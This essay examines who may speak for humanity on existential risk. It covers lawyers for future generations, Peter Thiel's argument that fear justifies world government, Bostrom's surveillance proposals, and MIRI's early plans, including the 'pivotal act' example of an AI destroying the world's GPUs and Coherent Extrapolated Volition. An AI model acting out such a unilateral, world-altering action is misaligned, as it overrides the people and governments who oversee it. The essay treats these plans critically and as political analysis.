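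Rubenstein's main example is a 2010 American law on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. The campaign groups Enough and Global Witness helped write a section that required companies to show that their minerals weren't funding the war. Congolese and American critics warned beforehand that companies would leave, and that minerals were only a small cause of the fighting. Rubenstein concludes that both predictions largely came true and that miners and their families suffered greatly, although Enough disputes this. She is kinder to Oxfam, which joined three Ghanaian organisations in 2011 in a report attacking Ghana's health insurance scheme. Official figures implied that the scheme covered 62 per cent of the population, but the organisations argued that the true figure might be as low as 18 per cent. The insurance authority called the research sloppy, then changed its method and produced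 a much lower estimate.

By her standard, the existential advocates' main problem is secrecy. They have advised governments and international organisations, but Bliss had to protect their confidentiality and describes specific projects only where he had permission, so outsiders can't check most of what the advocates did with their influence. He reports no misuse, and the Legal Priorities Project had only about a dozen people at its general meetings. But the case of the Congolese miners is a warning to anyone who wants to restrict a technology for humanity's sake. A lawsuit that shut a laboratory might prevent an epidemic, or it might delay a vaccine for patients who had no say in the lawsuit.

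Rubenstein's approach gives living people a way to complain about lawyers they never elected. It helps future people less, because anyone who misuses power against them today will be dead by the time they find out.

### A client who can't object

Laura Montanaro argues that self-appointed representatives can sometimes be democratic without an election. That is plausible when the people they represent can answer. Townsend and Lupin describe how someone can become a group's spokesperson by taking on the role when nobody in the group objects. Among the living this is often reasonable, because they had the chance to object. But people in the twenty-third century can't object now, so if silence were enough, every lawyer would have equal authority to speak for them, including one hired by an AI company to argue that they want the technology as soon as possible.

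Future people's verdict on the lawyers' work would be hard to interpret, even if they approved of it. Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so eventually change who is born. Suppose a ban on AI leaves the world poorer for two hundred years. Hardly anyone alive at the end of that time would have existed without the ban, so they would find it hard to say that it made them worse off. There would also be nobody left to blame the lawyers if they failed and everyone died.

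The checks must therefore come from people alive now. A court can provide some of them, because the other side has a lawyer and the judges must give reasons. The best-known example is a German case from March 2021. Since 1994 the constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with future generations in mind. Young people argued that the national climate law set targets only up to 2030 and so left drastic cuts for later. The Constitutional Court agreed that this threatened their freedom and ordered parliament to plan further ahead. Within three months parliament had raised the 2030 target for emission cuts from 55 to 65 per cent and moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

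Bliss calls the ruling perhaps the most striking example of courts protecting future generations. It is less radical than that suggests, because the court said that unborn people have no individual rights under the constitution. The young people won by defending their own rights, and they will live to face the consequences. Politicians can also undo part of what a court achieves, as the German parliament did in 2024 when it loosened the law by dropping the binding yearly limits for separate sectors such as transport. In the United States, a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case by 21 young people, *Juliana v. United States*, in 2020 because it didn't think judges could provide the remedy the plaintiffs wanted.

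A commissioner can act earlier than a court, which has to wait for someone to sue. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it. He could demand information from ministries and could delay bills by asking for time to examine them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament didn't replace him, and it abolished the office in 2010. A commissioner whom parliament can remove has some democratic authority, but is likely to lose the job if he becomes troublesome.

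Constitutional clauses are harder to abolish. Bliss cites a count of 81 national constitutions that mention future generations. The count is little evidence that these clauses are enforced, and the advocates themselves warned one another that a right on paper might change nothing. A clause also binds people who never agreed to it, including the later generations it is supposed to help, so a clause that can be amended seems better than one that can't, even though it offers less protection.

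None of these arrangements lets future people speak for themselves. The citizens' panels that the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed wouldn't either, though ordinary people would at least choose which future to imagine. But unlike most long-term problems, extinction could harm people who are already alive. A child born this year could easily be alive in 2100, so a lawyer who fears a catastrophe this century can find plenty of living clients. She needs to represent unborn people only if she wants a court to consider what would be lost in later centuries.

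Lawyers who act for a living client face an older problem, which is that she may not want what they want. Some American civil rights lawyers pressed for integrated schools when many Black parents cared more about the quality of the schools. In an internal report, the Legal Priorities Project mentions cases in which lawyers overrode their own plaintiffs, and says it wants to avoid this. A plaintiff harmed by a laboratory leak might sensibly accept a settlement. Her lawyers might prefer to keep fighting for a ruling that would protect everyone, but if they are acting for her, they should accept the settlement.

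### Three ways to speak

A lawyer who writes to her MP to say that she doesn't want everyone to die is speaking as one human being among others. She needs no authority for this, and her letter should count the same as anyone else's. The signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto also claimed to speak as human beings, although people listened to them mainly because they were famous scientists.

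A lawyer who says that a laboratory keeps a deadly virus behind a faulty door is speaking about a danger to humanity. Like anyone who gives a warning, she needs evidence but no mandate, and her law degree doesn't help much with the evidence. Bliss found that the advocates generally had no scientific training, so on viruses and AI they are passing on what experts have told them, and doubts about a warning are better put to those experts.

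Someone who warns of extinction speaks for humanity when she tells others what people want or would accept, and how much authority she needs depends on what she says. She can probably say that people would rather survive, since most of the people researchers have asked think extinction would be bad. She can't say that they would accept worldwide surveillance or a century without new medicines to make survival more likely. For that she would need the consent of the people affected, usually through a government they can vote out. One participant described existential risk work as "the most inclusive movement" because it tries to preserve everything. Even if a movement benefits everyone, its members need other people's consent before deciding what the rest of humanity should give up.

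A lawyer may tell a judge in a single hearing that she is frightened, that a laboratory's door is broken, and that future generations demand the laboratory's closure. The judge can believe the first statement and send an inspector to check the second. If the door is broken, he can close the laboratory under ordinary safety law without deciding what future generations demand.

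## Peter Thiel's warning about world government

The investor Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. Since 2024 he has argued in interviews, lectures and essays that a dictator could take over the world by frightening people with talk of its destruction. Closing every dangerous laboratory on Earth, for example, would require worldwide authority, and Thiel fears that authority at least as much as he fears the laboratories. He calls the dictator the Antichrist, the great enemy whom Christians have traditionally expected before the end of the world. Readers who don't believe in the Antichrist can still assess the argument, because most of it is about fear and governments.

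### A gap in two old stories

Thiel made the argument in February 2024 in *Political Theology*, a public interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He expanded it in *Apocalypse Now* and a second interview, both recorded on October 8 that year by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He starts from two works of fiction written before the First World War, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man becomes ruler of the world, but neither author gives people a good reason to submit to him.

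Thiel thinks nuclear weapons gave people a reason to accept world government. In 1900 hardly anyone could imagine human beings destroying the world. After 1945 a politician could describe Armageddon, the final catastrophe, and then offer "peace and safety". The phrase comes from one of Paul's letters, and Thiel treats it as the Antichrist's slogan. He cites the atomic scientists' "One World or None" as an early example. Nobody wants no world, he says, so people conclude that they want one world. He prefers to say "Antichrist or Armageddon", because both options sound terrible and people will look for a way to avoid both.

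Thiel told Cowen there was "a lot of truth" to warnings about nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and AI, and he told Hoover that effective altruists were "winning the argument" about AI in Silicon Valley. But he worries about the remedy. He says a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop everyone in the world from building a dangerous AI. People couldn't escape such a government by moving abroad, and they might never be able to overthrow it. He also expects its taxes to be high. He therefore considers totalitarian world government an existential risk as big as the technological ones.

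Thiel sees danger in stagnation too, because he thinks people become nastier and politics more autocratic when an economy stops growing. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes him as believing that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, which would explain why he finds calls to restrict it so threatening. But he also told Hoover that fear of technology may have slowed progress since the 1960s, and that the slowdown may have been better than "racing towards Armageddon".

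Thiel's reason for putting the Antichrist first is weak. He argues that everyone already worries about Armageddon but "no one's worried" about the Antichrist, so people should worry about him more. Neglect is a reason to look into a risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. This risk isn't especially neglected either. In the *Left Behind* novels, which have sold tens of millions of copies since 1995, the Antichrist becomes Secretary-General of the United Nations and persuades countries to disarm. A 2008 book on global catastrophes, co-edited by Nick Bostrom, includes a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan put the chance of a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years at 5 per cent.

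Cowen objected that the world seemed more likely to fall apart than to unite. He found it hard to imagine China taking over India, or any single power ruling much of the Middle East. Thiel replied that people had also expected chaos after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had got the Patriot Act and close tracking of money instead. This is a good example of fear enlarging a national government, but it doesn't show fear producing a world government. When Cowen asked what he would measure to see whether the West was muddling through, Thiel said he didn't think it was "a really empirical question", so it is difficult to know what evidence would change his mind.

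### From San Francisco to Rome

Thiel had already criticised Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg in the interview with Cowen. He attacked such people more harshly in four lectures he gave in San Francisco between September 15 and October 6, 2025. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) reports that the lectures sold out and that the audience was told to keep everything off the record, but recordings leaked. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he said in the opening lecture that the Antichrist of this century would oppose technology and want to end all science. "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer," he added, meaning Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

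Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in the second lecture Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who "argue for world government to stop science". In the third, he listed the features of an "Antichrist-like system" that he thinks already exists, including tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money".

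A legionnaire fights in someone else's army and needn't know the general's plans. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes Thiel to mean that the campaigners are the Antichrist's "unwitting infantry". That reading is charitable and fits Thiel's theory, in which the Antichrist gains power mainly through people's sincere fear. But "someone like Greta or Eliezer" sounds more like a description of the Antichrist himself. Thiel had also told Hoover that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even "as an effective altruist".

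Yudkowsky fits Thiel's description better than Bostrom does. He wants an international ban on the most advanced AI, and in 2023 he wrote in Time that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But he was proposing a treaty among existing states, and he wanted to stop one kind of AI, not all science.

Thiel then took the argument to Catholic audiences. He and Sam Wolfe published a first essay, "Voyages to the End of the World", in the November 2025 issue of the religious magazine First Things. He lectured in Rome in March 2026, and in July he and Wolfe published a second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", in the same magazine. It is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his former colleague Hans Küng, a theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace, though Lichtenberg presents it as a portrait of someone who regulates technology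 and the climate. Thiel and Wolfe compare Küng to Solovyov's Antichrist. They mention that young people fear climate change and AI, but they name no one who campaigns about either, so the leaked lectures remain the best evidence of what Thiel thinks of such people.

### What Bostrom wrote about surveillance

The best evidence for Thiel's account of the campaigners is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, so at present they can only hope the urn contains no black ones.

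Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, states can't reliably solve their most serious common problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. His threshold for devastation is far short of extinction: the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

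His argument for surveillance concerns weapons that anyone could make. He imagines that people could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one person in a million would use such a bomb:

8 billion ÷ 1 million = 8,000 people

If police stopped 99 per cent of 8,000 attackers, the remaining 80 would still destroy 80 cities. Bostrom concludes that full protection against inventions that make such attacks possible would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He sketches a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones.

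His argument for global governance concerns different dangers. A new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, or billions of people might each do a little damage that added up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Watching private citizens wouldn't stop a frightened government from launching its missiles, so governments would need a dependable way to restrain one another.

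Thiel misdescribes part of Bostrom's position, because Bostrom doesn't want to stop science. Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising" and says it would be harmful enough to count as an existential catastrophe itself, so the two men largely agree about stagnation. Thiel also told Cowen that Bostrom had suggested changing the culture "so that nobody will have heterodox ideas". Bostrom does list changing people's motives among the theoretical ways to make the world safe, but he thinks it has only limited promise.

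Thiel is closer to Bostrom's text on policing and world government, though he leaves out the conditions. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says his analysis doesn't settle whether more surveillance or a more unified world would be desirable. For some dangers he suggests much milder measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, or leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He also warns that building the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it for that purpose.

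*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is mainly exploratory, but not neutral. Near the end, Bostrom says his reflections give a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason in favour that other reasons may outweigh. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often misread Bostrom, and quotes his statement that the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional" to the probability of the hypothesis.

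That rule makes the case for surveillance more fragile than it appears. Someone who lowers her estimate of the hypothesis from 20 per cent to 2 per cent should consider the reason for worldwide surveillance ten times weaker. But the danger of tyranny stays the same, because a government can abuse the cameras whether or not anyone invents an easy bomb. Thiel could have based a good objection on this without calling Bostrom a legionnaire.

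### The same worry without the Antichrist

The German political theorist Schmelzle (2020) had already made a secular version of Thiel's argument in *Menschheit als Argument* ("Humanity as an Argument"). He asks what would happen to politics if many more people believed that humanity faced an existential risk, in the wide sense, that governments could prevent. He builds on the theory of securitisation, which the political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed in the 1990s. Securitising an issue means presenting it as a security threat to justify exceptional measures.

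Securitisation often fails because citizens can reply that safety is only one value among several. When the German government wanted telephone companies to store records of everyone's calls, protesters marched under the slogan "Freedom instead of fear". Schmelzle thinks that reply is harder to make when the survival of humanity is at stake. Without people there can be no freedom, art or justice, so survival looks like a condition of every other value.

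He expects appeals to humanity's survival to have three effects. They can narrow debate, so that people argue about how to meet the threat but not whether it justifies drastic action. They can authorise new powers, since almost any measure seems proportionate if the alternative is extinction. They can also undermine existing institutions, because people who believe a government's main duty is to keep humanity alive will stop respecting one that seems to be failing. Some may then act on their own. Schmelzle cites as an example environmental activists in Manchester who damaged about 80 large cars.

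This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a health minister honestly fears a plague and persuades parliament to let her detain travellers without a hearing. Ten years later, a minister with no interest in plagues can use the same law to detain journalists at the airport. The journalists would be no worse off if the first minister had been lying. The plague needn't be real either, since parliament passed the law because its members believed in it. An advocate therefore can't answer this criticism by proving that she is sincere.

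Schmelzle's scenarios are hypothetical, and his own examples support different conclusions. Drawing on a study by Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, he notes that the UN Security Council took on new powers after September 11, 2001, as did the World Health Organization during the SARS outbreak of 2003. But early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments banned exports of protective equipment and blamed one another. On climate change, he observes that growing pressure had so far broken up international cooperation instead of deepening it. He worries that a country might try to cool the planet alone by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and that other countries might use force to stop it, a future closer to Cowen's view than to Thiel's.

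The idea that survival outranks everything is also mistaken. People must be alive to enjoy anything else, yet they accept a small risk of dying when they drive to see their friends. In the same way, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction needn't outweigh every freedom. Schmelzle doesn't endorse the emergency powers he describes or ask people to stop giving warnings. He advises dealing with the dangers early, before anyone has an excuse to demand such powers.

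### Thiel's interests and his critics

Thiel's opponents have questioned his motives in turn. Lichtenberg calls his Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". Thiel has invested in AI companies and co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data tools to governments. He has also funded the campaigns of politicians who distrust international institutions, including J. D. Vance. Lichtenberg adds that none of this makes the theology insincere.

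The timing test slightly favors Thiel. He told Cowen that anti-communism was his formative political idea as a teenager, and he regards communism as an earlier attempt at a world state. If he remembers correctly, he feared a world state long before he had investments. His interests also conflict, since a government that watched everyone would presumably want software like Palantir's. Reason reports that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might use it. That makes Thiel an awkward messenger, but it doesn't make his argument any better or worse.

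Thiel's position is also awkward because, as Gizmodo pointed out, he once funded Yudkowsky, whose institute still hoped at the time to build a safe AI itself. Thiel may have changed his mind. But this history is slight evidence of Yudkowsky's sincerity, since someone who mainly wanted money or influence would have had good reason to keep a billionaire patron happy.

The Bible gives Thiel less support than he suggests. In 1 Thessalonians 5:3 Paul writes that when people say "peace and safety", sudden destruction will come upon them. He doesn't mention an Antichrist or any other ruler there. Some scholars think the phrase echoes Roman imperial propaganda, which would help Thiel, but others doubt that Rome had such a slogan. Thiel also cites Matthew 24:6 for the claim that the Antichrist will take power by talking about Armageddon, but in that verse Jesus only tells his followers not to be alarmed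 by wars and rumours of wars. Thiel uses the Greek name katechon for the force that holds the enemy back, which comes from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what it is. Thiel told Hoover that his thesis was speculative and that he didn't know how literally to take these passages.

Catholic critics have objected mainly to Thiel's politics. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, called Thiel's work "a sustained act of heresy against the liberal consensus". According to Yuin Labs' *Termites*, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro complained that on Thiel's view any attempt to regulate AI becomes "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist". This objection is serious, because such a view would reject a modest safety rule and a world dictatorship alike. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, in *Desacralize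 the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), opposes the idea that Christians need a political power to hold back the Antichrist.

In their July essay, Thiel and Wolfe also leave out that Benedict XVI, its hero, called for a world authority. In his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), Benedict wrote of an "urgent need of a true world political authority", whose tasks would include disarmament and protecting the environment. He wanted law to limit it and smaller bodies to keep their own powers, so he wasn't asking for a dictatorship.

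Thiel's defenders can be just as quick to diagnose their opponents. *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic*, a defence of Thiel in First Things, calls the demand for a world state "envy's political form" and treats Benanti's criticism as a symptom of his "escalating mimetic anxieties". "Mimetic" refers to the theory of Thiel's teacher René Girard that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals. The article gives no evidence about Benanti's state of mind to support its diagnosis.

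### Would-be tyrants and ordinary worriers

If Thiel is right, a would-be world dictator would talk about Armageddon all the time. It doesn't follow that people who talk about Armageddon all the time want to be dictators. Suppose that one public figure in 10,000 would seize control of the world if she could, and that she warns constantly of catastrophe. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the other 9,999, or about 500 people, give the same warnings because they are worried. All these figures are invented. The chance that someone who gives the warning is the would-be dictator is then

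1 ÷ (1 + 500) ≈ 0.2 per cent

Given her warning, she is about twenty times more likely to be guilty than a public figure picked at random, but she is still almost certainly innocent. To tell her apart from the other 500, people would have to look at what she proposes. They could ask whether her remedy has a time limit, whether a court can overrule it, and whether she would accept it if somebody else were in charge.

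The weaker claim, that the campaigners are helping a future tyrant without knowing it, could be true without showing that a treaty on AI is too dangerous. A treaty may create an office that a tyrant later captures, but postal services, censuses and police forces also gave later tyrants useful tools. To make his case, Thiel would have to compare the chance of capture with the chance of the disaster the treaty might prevent, and he does not.

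Fear of the Antichrist can also serve people who want power. Reason reports that in the San Francisco lectures Thiel praised an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse", and admired the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s for acting as a "rogue thing" outside the State Department. All three of Schmelzle's effects could follow from this attitude. People who see regulators as servants of the Antichrist won't debate the details of a regulation, may excuse much lawbreaking by the regulators' opponents, and will think less of the United Nations. Thiel partly admits the danger. He told Cowen that whatever holds back the Antichrist may turn into the Antichrist, and cited American anti-communism, which after 1989 became a project for governing the world.

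### Nuclear treaties without a world state

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of Thiel's theory, since he dates the new politics of fear from their invention. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Five years later governments began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit and then reduce their own arsenals. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, a low number that Bostrom credits partly to treaties, and the world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

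The fear of nuclear war did not lead to a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but it has no army and reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of five nuclear powers can veto a response. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Thiel might say that the world was lucky, or that people weren't frightened enough. But two generations lived with that fear while their governments stayed sovereign, and nine of those governments kept nuclear weapons.

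Governments have still exploited the fear. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, saying that it had weapons of mass destruction, and found no stockpiles. That supports Schmelzle's claim that belief in a danger can authorise force even when the danger doesn't exist. But the extra power went to the United States, already the strongest country in the world, rather than to an international body.

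The comparison has limits, because nuclear weapons are unusually easy to control. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh, whereas anyone can copy software. If building the most dangerous AI requires an enormous data centre, governments could inspect those buildings much as they inspect enrichment plants. But if someone could eventually build it on a laptop, a ban would require monitoring much closer to what Thiel describes.

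Thiel doesn't reject treaties altogether. He told Hoover that countries should negotiate trade agreements but always send people who don't believe in free trade, because those people will read the details and hold out for better terms. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted a treaty on AI should send someone who fears world government.

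## Safety advocates who planned to build powerful AI first

Peter Thiel complains about people who want governments to control AI. The institute he once funded started with a bolder plan, to build a superhuman AI itself. It published this plan, which is the most direct evidence that some advocates have wanted control.

### From building it to banning it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The "singularity" is the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated its purpose on tax forms until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A "friendly" AI is one that stays good for people however powerful it becomes.

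The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its founders first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality (MIRI, 2024). In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he first published at the age of 20, Yudkowsky wished his readers a "Singularity-promoting read" and signed himself "Navigator". He soon decided that he had been completely wrong about morality. Around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe, though it still planned to build AI. Its main effort has changed several times since.

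| Period | MIRI's main effort, by its own account |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Reaching smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | Working out how to make such an AI friendly |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities devoted to existential risk and clear thinking |
| From 2013 | Mathematical research on how ideal agents reason |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new line of research with more engineering |
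| Since 2023 | Persuading governments and the public to stop |

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the latest research had "largely failed". The institute now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they won't, it wants them at least to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspend the most advanced research.

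MIRI still wants superintelligence, and says in a footnote to its strategy that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed it. Yudkowsky and Soares would like people to make themselves smarter before trying again. MIRI is therefore campaigning against something it wants, contrary to what Cremer and Kemp suspected of the field.

MIRI says it changed its plan because it lost hope in a technical solution and because the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. A cynic could answer that it gave up on building the most powerful machine in the world because it couldn't work out how. Both accounts may be true, but a failed research programme is weak evidence of whether people would have given up power within their reach.

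### One decisive act

A safe AI would not be enough if somebody else could build a dangerous one the following year. People at MIRI therefore came to talk about a "pivotal act", one action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he said was not a real proposal, was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. Such an AI would only have to do that one job and stop, without governing anyone.

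That would be a modest task for a superintelligence, but it was an extraordinary plan for a charity in California. It meant destroying other people's computers in every country, which is a crime in most of them. Governments would try to seize the machine that did it, so whoever controlled it would have to be able to resist them all. Like Russell's threats against the Soviet Union, the plan had a limited purpose but needed overwhelming force.

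One of MIRI's defenders, in *What about the “Task AGI” and “pivotal act” stuff?*, sees a "huge enormous gulf" between trying to take over the world and saying that somebody should act, ideally somebody with as much legitimacy as possible. The distinction is a good one, but it fits MIRI's later years, when its staff mostly discussed what the owner of a powerful AI ought to do, better than it fits 2004, when Yudkowsky was writing rules for his own programming team. MIRI's old aims are also an uncertain guide to its present ones. In a discussion of its latest fundraising appeal, a MIRI staff member (2025), speaking personally, found it hard to draw general lessons from its record because different people had championed different projects.

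Some people who share MIRI's fears still criticise its early plan. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who was arguing against it as early as 2004, writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that the plan was bad even given what people knew then, and would have been bad even if the engineering had turned out to be easy. He argues that the institute would have been staking everyone's future on its own new and disputed moral philosophy, and might have overlooked dangers that were hard to recognise.

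In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one reader replied that nobody had ever called the plan good. As this reader understood it, the pitch was that the plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. If so, critics have to show that some alternative was better, not just list the plan's faults. Another reader argued that a group could try to solve the safety problem and, if it failed, not build the AI.

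That second defence relies on the group to mark its own work. Suppose that ten groups adopt this policy, that none of them has really solved the problem, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of realising this. The figures are invented, and the groups judge independently. The chance that all ten hold back is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the groups switches on a dangerous machine in good faith. One careful group is fairly safe, but anyone who hears the argument "somebody has to do it, and it had better be us" can use it.

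### What humanity would want if it knew more

Anyone who builds a superintelligence has to decide what it should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI work this out from people's wishes, rather than have his programmers choose. It would determine what people would want if they knew more, could think longer and better, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

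Yudkowsky explains the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would be obedient but not helpful, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. The AI would make the same kind of correction for everybody alive, on much harder questions. Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability of a person's improved wishes "spread", contradictions among them "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining them to the actual person "distance". If the AI found too much spread and muddle, it was supposed to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

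Yudkowsky first suggested that the AI should weigh improved wishes by their strength and clarity, so that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might balance a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also suggested that the AI should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Two days later he doubted that such rules should be fixed at the start, because a rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove by compromise. He left both the suggestions and his doubts in the paper.

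Much of the paper is about keeping the programmers' own opinions out of the AI. He calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He guessed that humanity would later want a bill of rights, but he declined to include one because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also imagined that programmers from al-Qaeda were building the AI. He would advise them to consult everyone on Earth rather than write their religion into it, so he followed the same advice himself, applying the symmetry test more strictly than most political movements do.

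The programmers would keep some power all the same. They could not adjust the running AI to get a result they preferred, which Yudkowsky counts as taking over the world. But they could refuse to go ahead, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted future and answer yes or no. If the first design failed, he thought they should be allowed about three attempts. He measured the influence this would give them in bits, the unit of information:

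log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

Bits measure how many options a person has, not how much depends on the choice. The Last Judge would have only one bit and would use it to decide the future of the species.

The programmers would also choose the procedure, including what counts as knowing more and how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky admitted that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision". He rejected a design that gave each person a separate wish, because people could never go back to deciding together, whereas a collective could always vote to let individuals go their own way. When a libertarian reader worried that the majority might then coerce everyone else, Yudkowsky agreed that it might. If 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish, he wrote, they could vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he saw no way to rule this out without imposing his own values.

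The hardest problem is consent. Yudkowsky wrote that in ordinary life nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's deeper wishes while that person protests. He thought a superintelligence might be an exception because it could predict the person far better than a politician could. But human beings would decide to switch the machine on, and many living people would presumably protest. Yudkowsky argued in a June 2004 mailing list message that if the AI works correctly, setting it in motion is itself an act of humanity's collective will. On that view, the programmers would find out whether humanity had authorised them only after they had switched the AI on.

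People can normally challenge anyone who claims to speak for them, as Saward stressed. Under coherent extrapolated volition, improved versions of people, which exist only in a machine's calculations, can overrule the real ones. The proposal is a serious attempt to avoid imposing anyone's values, but it assumes that a few programmers may choose how to combine everyone else's values without asking them.

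The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a more practical objection in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He thought the proposal was clearer than the institute's earlier guidelines, which relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but complained that it still paid too little attention to politics before the singularity. He warned that a government that learned of the project might send soldiers, however fair the design was.

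Yudkowsky discouraged political argument for a different reason. He thought people enjoyed it too much. On the institute's mailing list, anyone who wanted to discuss what sort of world the AI would create had to donate $10 for 48 hours of argument, or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity, though pointing out a problem was free. The rule was partly a joke, but it also discouraged people from discussing their own future.

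The paper is evidence against a crude wish to rule, since a would-be dictator has little reason to deny himself an extra vote. But the machine did not exist, so Yudkowsky was giving up nothing he had. His critics' motives were also questioned. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, one opponent of the plan looked for unflattering reasons behind the critics' objections, starting with his own. He concluded that he couldn't trust any of them, but he didn't think Yudkowsky's side reasoned much better.

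### The founders of OpenAI and their emails

OpenAI's founders also hoped to build powerful AI first, and their private messages can be used to test their stated motives. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from 2015 to 2018. Some came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Sam Altman, and OpenAI released others under the heading "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". Each side was trying to embarrass the other, so the collection probably contains the worst that either could find, but not everything an impartial reader would want.

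In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

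OpenAI never adopted this arrangement, and Altman also promised to support regulation. But under the plan, five rich, unelected men would have decided what was good for the world. Neither correspondent asked who had given them the right to decide, whereas Yudkowsky had spent thirty pages worrying about that question.

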